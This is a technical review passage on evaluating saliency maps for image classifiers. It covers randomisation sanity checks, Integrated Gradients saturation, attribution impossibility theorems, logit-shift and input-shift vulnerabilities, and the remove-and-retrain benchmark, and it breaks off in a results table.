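The argument began before the sanity checks, with a short paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They compared a trained network's Integrated Gradients maps for MNIST digits with a randomised network's, and found that the maps' absolute values had a rank correlation of nearly 1. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that taking absolute values and using a black baseline were enough to produce this result.

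With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients must give every black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Without signs, these pixels share the lowest rank in both maps, and the two rankings agree for that reason alone. If a fraction $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

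When pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, the rank correlation between the maps is 0.86 if half the pixels are black and 0.98 if 80 percent are. If the signs are kept, the black pixels' zero scores fall in the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive scores, and the correlation disappears.

Sundararajan and Taly checked this on 50 digits. The signed correlation fell to zero as they randomised the network. When they used absolute values and left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the input, since two random vectors multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.42. In the signed maps, parts of an "8" switched from positive to negative, and the sum of the scores shrank as the prediction for the digit collapsed.

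Adebayo and colleagues addressed these concerns in the sanity checks by also reporting signed correlations, but they still counted the visible outline against Integrated Gradients. They also pointed out that a heatmap usually can't show what its scores add up to. Sundararajan and Taly concede part of this, ask for more careful visualisations, and say explicitly that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy. So the failure is mainly in the unsigned picture, and working with the signed scores avoids most of it.

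### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background, so a trained network and a random one can both respond only to the digit. If the saliency maps for both networks highlight the digit, both maps may be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, extend this concern to ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

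They express it as a causal graph with four variables. $T$ is the task, meaning a distribution of images and labels. $X$ is the image, $M$ records whether the network is trained or random, and $S$ is the map. The arrows are

$$T \to X, \qquad T \to M, \qquad X \to S, \qquad M \to S$$

The task influences both the images and what the trained network has learned. This creates a second route between the network and the map, $M \leftarrow T \to X \to S$, along which the two can be associated without one causing the other. Statisticians call it a back-door path. Yona and Greenfeld close it by holding the task fixed and then averaging over tasks:

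$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

where $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. Adebayo and colleagues looked only at natural tasks, but the formula covers any task in which the image $x$ could occur.

The causal graph adds less than the experiments do, because the test already compares the trained and randomised networks on the same image, and fixing the image $X$ blocks the back-door path. But the trained network still differs from task to task, so a saliency method can look insensitive to randomisation on one task and sensitive on another.

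In their first experiment, Yona and Greenfeld deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST pictures and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. Even on an intact digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network. They then added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both were 99 percent accurate. For each network, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that its task required.

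The ImageNet version used pairs of small photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. Their positions were random, and the correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it was about 77 percent accurate. For an espresso beside a baboon, the fine-tuned network's gradient maps highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from the same network before fine-tuning, highlighted both pictures. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the gradient.

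These tasks have a known right answer, which the original tests lacked. But the evidence is example maps without similarity scores. The experiments also don't test the narrower finding that Guided Backpropagation largely ignores the upper layers, because the lower layers were random too in the random networks and may have changed during fine-tuning. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both methods they tried pass when the task is suitable.

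### Why noise scores well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity score to rank methods. Two patches $A$ and $B$, taken from the same place in the maps before and after randomisation, have a low SSIM if their scores don't vary together. Unrelated noise meets this condition. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, zero covariance minimises the expected absolute SSIM, and that the minimum is at most

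$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where the symbols are those of the SSIM formula. With $C_2 = 0.0009$ and both variances equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04. Two patches with equal means and a correlation of 0.5 would score 0.52.

A procedure that ignored the network and drew a random number for each pixel would seem almost perfectly sensitive to the weights, because its map would change after they were randomised. Running it twice on the same network would reveal the problem, since the map would change then too. This check can't detect noise in a gradient, which is identical on every run. Gradients of deep ReLU networks have statistics much like those of noise, so a low SSIM may reflect this noise as well as any real dependence on what the network learned. Rescaling the maps doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of learning.

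### What remains below the random layers

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so for most of the test a random top sits on trained lower layers. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g\big(\phi(x), \theta_R\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $\theta_R$ are the random weights of the upper part $g$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g$ can't respond to it either, whatever its weights. A faithful map must then give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

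Suppose the lower part has two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - 5)$, and the input is (3, 1, 2). The second unit is inactive, so the third input is irrelevant with either set of top weights below. With top weights of 2 and 1, the gradient is (2, −2, 0). With random top weights of −0.7 and 0.4, it is (−0.7, 0.7, 0). The gradient is correct for both networks, and every nonzero entry has changed sign, but the absolute values are identical after rescaling.

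Binder and colleagues saw the same pattern in VGG-16 when they randomised only the layers after the twelfth. In LRP maps, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed relevant, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. Maps of the activity at layer 12 already showed much of this pattern.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues derive a formula that gives the weaker group at most about a 3 percent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. The result covers only a single unit with normally distributed weights, but it fits what they observed in whole networks.

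Skip connections preserve still more. In a ResNet, a skip connection copies a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. Near a given image, the network is then roughly

$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

and randomising the layer changes only $A$. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained correlated with their old values, and the LRP map barely changed. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that still behaved much as before. This argument applies best to the randomisation of single layers, because a random output layer destroys the predictions even in a ResNet.

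### Failing one test and winning another

These arguments arose because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. For each saliency method, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on randomisation tests, but replacing the regions they scored highest hurt the prediction much more than replacing those chosen by the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients.

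A deletion test only requires a method to rank the regions well. In a photograph of one object, the regions that strongly activate the lower layers are probably mostly the ones the decision depends on. A clean map of that activity can therefore do well with little information from the upper layers, while noise in a gradient disturbs the ranking.

However, a good score on a deletion test doesn't establish that a method is sound. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring patches makes the images partly implausible and that altering them differently would give different results. Results on VGG-16 in *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) also give reason for caution. On selectivity, a deletion-type measure on which lower is better, Guided Backpropagation at an early layer scored 3.28, a random map 3.57 and Integrated Gradients 4.84.

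The noise argument also doesn't explain all the evidence against LRP. Sixt and colleagues found nearly identical LRP maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph. Their network had all its trained weights, so random upper layers can't explain the result.

### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) introduced a smooth version of the test that averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also randomises layers from the input upwards, so that no trained layers remain below the random ones.

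Averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad considerably and hardly changed that of Guided Backpropagation or the $z^+$ rule of LRP, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for a small part of the gap.

Their efficient version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

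$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to the fully random network's map $\hat e$:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If 90 percent of the scores fall in one bin and 10 percent in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads them evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the result is about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues expect a rise because a random network should give a less informative map. But a histogram doesn't record where in the image the scores are, so if randomisation moved the high scores from the bird to the sky without changing the set of scores, the result would be zero.

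The efficient test changed the rankings substantially and placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random maps scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them. No method was best across all the networks and datasets.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, by checking whether their results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, all three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. One of the repaired tests scored highest in each of the 16 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. Every attribution method's output changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of the methods pass if passing only requires that the weights affect the output.

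### One map, several verdicts

Reruns on newer networks show how much the choice of measure matters. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, randomised a small transformer for medical images. The network cuts each image into 196 patches and computes its logit from a score for each patch, so the scores form a built-in map. On 28 images, Angelakis compared this map with other methods, including Attention Rollout, which follows the network's attention weights from layer to layer, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the predictions.

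| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention Rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in map hardly changed after randomisation when measured by cosine similarity. But its rank correlation with the original map was slightly negative, and the top patches of the two maps overlapped about as much as expected by chance (0.10). Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive scores. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even though their rank correlation is −1. Angelakis calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method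 on all the measures, but its top patches overlapped more than those of every other method except Attention Rollout.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so it can miss a reversal of sign. The gradients (2, −2, 0) and (−0.7, 0.7, 0) have a correlation of −1, which this measure would score as no change. Two common correlations can also fall at different rates. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the classification layer reduced the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary one.

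A randomisation test also needs a cutoff for how low the similarity score must be to pass. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every weight of a network and recomputed its masks for 100 ImageNet images. The new masks had a correlation of 0.28 and a cosine similarity of 0.36 with the originals, but the regions selected at a threshold of 0.5 had an overlap of only 0.04. The paper reasonably concludes that the masks depend on the weights, though the correlation suggests that some common pattern remained.

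*FedXCrop* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a partial similarity. It randomised a crop-disease classifier from the top down and compared maps for 40 images of apple plants. With the classifier's head and last feature block random, the rank correlation between the original and new maps was 0.37 for Grad-CAM and 0.81 for SmoothGrad. Randomising the next group of blocks as well reduced the SmoothGrad figure to 0.32. *FedXCrop* attributes much of the SmoothGrad map to image structure independent of what the classifier learned. But randomising those blocks would not have changed the map so much if the image alone had produced it, so the figures suggest that SmoothGrad depended on the weights learned there.

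Very different computations can produce similar maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the input, and measures how far this distribution moves under randomisation. The distance rose to about the level expected for fully random networks. Yet on the transformer ViT-B/16, the maps from a version of LRP kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals. The change in the paths doesn't make those maps better evidence, because a user sees only the map.

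### What follows from a pass or a failure

If a method always gives the same map for two networks that have learned different things, the map can't explain what either learned. An edge detector fails in this way. To draw this conclusion, we need maps that never differ between the networks over many images, and preferably several tasks, because two networks may use the same pixels of one picture. Guided Backpropagation fails less completely, since its maps depend on the lower layers.

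If the maps from before and after randomisation are partly similar, the tester has to find out why. Keeping the signs of the scores and leaving out pixels that must score zero removes two artificial causes of similarity. Binder and colleagues also suggest counting only inputs to which the lower layers respond, and excluding anything that passes through skip connections. They admit that such corrections are hard to define in general and may have to differ between architectures, which would remove the test's main advantage.

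A pass is even weaker evidence. A method could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and present the output as a map. The map would be the same on every run and change entirely when any weight changed, so the method would pass both the parameter and the label test, even though its scores would have nothing to do with the prediction. The input gradient is far better founded, but it measures local sensitivity, and a pass doesn't show that the network relies on the inputs with the highest scores. In the two-input linear model, the gradient changes with the weights as it should, but still gives the higher score to the input that contributes less.

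*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, uses random networks as only one of its controls. The random networks show whether a difference in map quality between groups of patients requires learned weights. A filter that marks small bright spots without any classifier shows how much the image alone could explain. To test whether the classifier relies on a lesion, the audit fills in the lesion using the surrounding tissue and measures the drop in the classifier's score. It then subtracts the average drop caused by filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

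## Can a saliency map tell what happens when an input is changed?

Filling in a lesion changes an image a great deal, while the gradient describes only very small changes. The two can disagree about what matters even in a simple function. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Moving either input slightly leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero for both. Setting one input to zero also changes nothing, because the other is enough, but setting both to zero lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives yet another number. Along its path both inputs grow together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for each until they reach 0.5 and zero from there on, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

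| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 for each input | Does a tiny change in this input alter the output? |
| Removing one input | No change | Does the output need this input while the other is present? |
| Removing both inputs | Output falls by 1 | Does the output need at least one of them? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 for each input | What share of the rise from the baseline does this input get? |

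All four results are correct, but they answer different questions. The zero gradient, for example, doesn't show that the network ignores $x_1$. The score of 0.5 is also easy to misread, because adding or removing $x_1$ never changes the output by 0.5. Adding it to an empty input raises the output by 1, and removing it from the full input has no effect. Here 0.5 happens to be the average of those two changes.

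Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of this shape to argue for DeepLIFT, because gradients and the removal of single inputs both miss the contribution. This kind of flat response is called saturation, and it can mislead even when it isn't perfectly flat. For the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, the output rises from 0 to 0.99 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.03. Sundararajan and colleagues based an axiom on this problem. It requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output differs too. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, but the gradient does not.

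Methods that compare an input with its absence, such as Integrated Gradients, can still miss the effect of increasing that input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) discusses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, which is zero until the inputs add up to more than 2. For the input (1, 0.5) and a baseline of zero, the function is flat along the whole path, so the gradient and Integrated Gradients are both zero for both inputs. But raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 would raise the output to 0.5.

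### Saturation in trained networks

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. They raised the brightness of 30 photographs from black to normal and recorded the score of the top class. The score levelled off for every photograph, for most of them at about a fifth of normal brightness. The logits and the activity of the intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax squashing high scores towards 1 does not fully explain the effect. The researchers suspect that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned the features well.

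One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the network evidently didn't need them. In the blacked-out picture, most of the high gradients were still outside the camera. At low brightness, where the score was climbing, the high gradients were on the camera.

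How much saturation matters seems to depend on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues compared several methods for choosing which pixels to erase from an MNIST digit to make a classifier classify it as a different digit. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that on ImageNet networks, Integrated Gradients often does not draw its scores mainly from the part of the path where the output rises. They split the path where the logit had made 90 percent of its total rise, on average 28 percent of the way along for Inception-v3 and 49 percent for VGG-19. By completeness, the scores from the flat remainder add up to only 10 percent of the total, but the individual scores there were large. Over 2,500 images, the vector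 of scores from the flat part was 2.5 times as long as the one from the rising part for Inception-v3, and 1.7 times as long for VGG-19.

Inputs can get large scores even when the output doesn't change, because positive and negative scores cancel. If a network computes $x_1 - x_2$ and both inputs grow together from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0, but Integrated Gradients gives the inputs scores of 1 and −1. In the image networks, the two parts of the path also gave quite different maps, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 for Inception-v3. Maps from only the part where the output rises did better on a deletion-type measure and changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. The researchers had no correct map to compare these with, so they recommend only plotting the output along the path and checking where the scores come from.

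### An impossibility theorem

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but not that each score predicts what happens when its input changes. For example, a positive score for income doesn't guarantee that a higher income would raise the output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than random guessing.

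The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. Completeness may be relative to a single baseline or to the average output over a set of baselines. Linearity means that the map for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a family of methods based on the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a feature over every possible order of adding the features.

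One input is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models that both output 0 at the baseline:

- Model A has slope 1 throughout, so its output at the input is 1.
- Model B rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls with slope −2, so its output at the input is also 1.

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. But if the input increases to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.8, so the direction of the change can't be predicted from the score alone.

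Nothing is special about the slope −2. For any slope $s$, a model can pass through (1, 1) with that slope from 0.75 onwards, and a straight line can connect it to the baseline:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1 - 0.25s}{0.75}\,x & \text{if } x \le 0.75 \\[2mm] 1 + s(x-1) & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Its score is 1 whatever the value of $s$. The score is therefore compatible with every possible response to a small change.

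Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in the language of hypothesis tests. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about a model, such as $H_0$, that a small increase in a feature lowers the output, and $H_1$, that it raises it. The user sees the map $\Phi(f)$ and follows some rule $h$, which gives the probability of deciding for $H_1$. The sensitivity of the rule is its worst chance of being right when $H_1$ is true, and the specificity is its worst chance of being right when $H_0$ is true:

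$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f)), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big(1 - h(\Phi(f))\big)$$

Someone who ignores the map and decides for $H_1$ 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two figures add up to 1. A perfect test would reach 2. The theorem is that, for a complete and linear method,

$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) + \mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1$$

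In the example, a user who sees the score 1 and answers "rises" with probability $q$ is right about A with probability $q$ and about B with probability $1 - q$. More elaborate rules don't help, because the score is the same for both models.

The theorem assumes that the question is about the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood doesn't determine its behaviour on the way to the baseline. Linear models fail this second condition. For them, a score divided by $x_i - x'_i$ is exactly the slope, so the map gives the correct answer. ReLU networks meet the condition because they can represent any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces.

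With more than one feature, the argument also needs linearity, because completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. A method could in principle divide that total in a way that reflects what the model does nearby. But for models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, linearity splits the problem into one-feature problems, and completeness determines the attribution in each, as before.

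The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better than a model built as a counterexample. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran tests of this kind on networks trained on eight datasets, where Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did about as well as random guessing. They consider uses such as finding spurious features, which a model should ignore, and recourse, which means advising a person on what to change to get a different decision. A bank customer who tries to raise their income because it has a positive score could be facing a model like B.

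Features that carry the same information create a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" refers to ranking the features, not to the sum of the scores. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, and one training run produces a network that uses only the first while another produces one that uses only the second. Both networks predict equally well. A faithful ranking must put a different input on top for each network, so it can't be stable across runs. Changing only the first input would affect the first network's prediction but not the second's.

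### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. It is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, and these signs correctly give the direction of each model's response to a small enough change in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient shows what happens when the change is infinitesimal.

How small is small enough depends on how sharply the function bends. If its second derivative never exceeds $K$ in size, then for a change $h$ in a single input

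$$\big|f(x+h) - f(x) - f'(x)\,h\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}Kh^2$$

With a gradient of −2 and a curvature bound of $K = 4$, increasing an input by 0.1 should lower the output by 0.2, with an error of at most 0.02. Increasing it by 1 should lower the output by 2, but the error could then be as large as the predicted change. No such bound holds at the kinks in a ReLU network, and users rarely know $K$ anyway. Substituting one DNA base for another changes the input by a fixed amount, so the gradient can predict the effect only if the network is nearly linear over that distance.

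In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function with a given slope at one point can do almost anything elsewhere. The user has to know something more about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its slope can change, before a gradient constrains its behaviour away from that point.

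The model itself remains available for questioning. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once a user has defined the task precisely, simply evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods. For models A and B, a single extra evaluation at 1.1 settles the matter. Harder questions need more evaluations. If 5 percent of the permitted changes to an application would reverse a bank's decision, then 60 changes drawn at random will include at least one of them with probability

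$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The user needs more evaluations when successful changes are rarer or when there are many separate questions to answer. Attribution maps were meant to avoid this computation, and a map can still help the user choose where to look first.

### Adding the same function to every logit

A gradient map can be an exact derivative and still mislead, if it is the derivative of the wrong quantity. A softmax classifier turns the logits $S_1, \dots, S_C$ into probabilities

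$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$. The probabilities stay the same for every input, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. For example, if a classifier has logits $x_1$ and $x_2$ and we add $100x_3$ to both, $x_3$ dominates the gradient of either logit, although changing $x_3$ cannot change a prediction.

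Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG-19 by summing the activity in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplying it by 10 and adding the result to all the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the network's output probabilities. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the term doesn't affect the training loss. Lerma and Lucas think the same problem could arise by accident.

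If training places no constraint on $g$, it is puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks look like anything at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain a hidden model of what the images of each class look like. If the classes are equally common, one can read $e^{S_c(x)}$, divided by a constant, as the probability density of image $x$ within class $c$. The constant disappears on taking logarithms and differentiating, so

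$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

On this reading, the map shows which changes would make the picture more typical of its class. If the hidden model resembles the real distribution of images, the gradient will have recognisable structure. That structure would not mean that the gradient explains the decision, because a pixel pattern can be typical of every class and so not help to distinguish between them.

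To test this idea, the researchers trained several versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training objective that pulled the hidden density towards the real one, another had an objective that pushed it away, and a third was penalised for large gradients. The researchers then generated images by repeatedly adjusting random inputs to raise a logit, and had a separately trained network classify the results. It recognised the intended class in 59 percent of images from the ordinary network, 73 percent from the one with the improved density and 16 percent from the one with the worsened density. Of these three networks, the one with the improved density also had the clearest gradient maps, and the one with the worsened density had the noisiest.

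Penalising large gradients doesn't train the density directly, yet 80 percent of the images from the network trained this way were recognisable, the best result of all. Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain this, and smoothness may account for some of what they attribute to density. Maps from the two improved networks were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. Because these maps came from other networks, their success can't come from information about the ordinary network's weights. It probably comes from what the images have in common.

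One remedy is to differentiate a quantity in which $g$ cancels. The difference between two logits, $S_a - S_b$, is such a quantity, and it equals $\log(p_a/p_b)$, so its gradient shows what favours class $a$ over class $b$. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend a related correction for DeepLIFT, which is to subtract the average score over all classes. The gradient of a probability also works, and it turns out to be a weighted sum of logit differences:

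$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \sum_k p_k \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes Grad-CAM maps for a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. The map for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the dog. The map for the "tiger cat" probability subtracts the maps of the other classes, which removes the highlighting on the dog.

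Researchers disagree about whether to prefer probabilities to logits in general. An earlier paper by Lerma and Lucas, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), favours probabilities because the training loss depends on them, with the logits only an intermediate step. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated logits instead. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which uses networks with known relevant features, maps of the logits located those features better. This doesn't contradict the argument about $g$, which shows what can go wrong with logits but not how often it does.

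Taking the gradient of a probability also brings back saturation. With two classes, the formula above reduces to $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Features within one picture rank the same as they do for the logit difference, but scores from different pictures are no longer comparable. For Integrated Gradients the factor also changes along the path, so the softmax can give some parts of the path less weight and others more, as Miglani and colleagues note. For most purposes the logit difference is the safer choice, if the user can name the rival class.

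Many networks don't have this problem. A classifier for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a protein binds to a sequence, often has one logit $S$ and a sigmoid output $p = 1/(1 + e^{-S})$. The probability then determines the logit, $S = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so adding any nonzero function to the logit changes the predictions.

Nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the training loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. The new gradient would be correct, but it would be useless for predicting the effect of any input change large enough to notice.

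### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, altered the other end of the network. They added a constant vector $m$ to every input and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate. If a unit computes $w^{T}x + b$, the new unit computes

$$w^{T}(x + m) + (b - w^{T}m) = w^{T}x + b$$

and everything above it is unaffected. Their first network classified MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second took the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit.

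Gradient maps were identical before and after the shift, as were Guided Backpropagation maps, but gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps. For example, for the model $f(x) = 2x$ with an input of 1, gradient × input is 2. If the input is shifted by −1 to 0 and the model is changed to $2x + 2$ to compensate, the output is still 2, but gradient × input is 0.

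Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues define as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. That value moves from 0 to −1 along with the digits, but the baseline matches the shift only if every pixel shifts by the same amount. When they shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for all the baselines they tried. They also showed how to choose a shift that gives a particular digit almost any gradient × input map, and demonstrated this with a hand-drawn cat.

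They conclude that methods which fail this test are unreliable. A narrower reading is that the baseline must be shifted along with the data. If one adds $m$ to both the baseline and the input, the difference $x - x'$ and all the gradients along the path stay the same, and Integrated Gradients passes for every shift, including the checkerboard. The maps changed because the fixed baseline represented a different picture after the shift. The same thing happens when programmers subtract the average colour from photographs before training, as they often do. A baseline of zero then represents a picture of average colour, and black becomes a negative number.

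## Do large gradients mark the inputs that an image classifier relies on?

A deletion test can check whether a classifier relies on the pixels with the largest gradients. But Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the prediction score may fall only because the altered photograph is unlike the training images.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent on the intact photographs to 0.5 percent on the altered ones. A new ResNet-50, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.5 percent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to name the object, and missing information explains only about 13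 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR) on this comparison. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the result. If the map found the informative pixels, the new network should classify images poorly. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), and averaged the results of five training runs for each setting. As controls, they removed random pixels or the pixels that an edge filter scored highest.

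With 90 percent of the pixels removed, the new networks had these accuracies, in percent:

| How the pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| At random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
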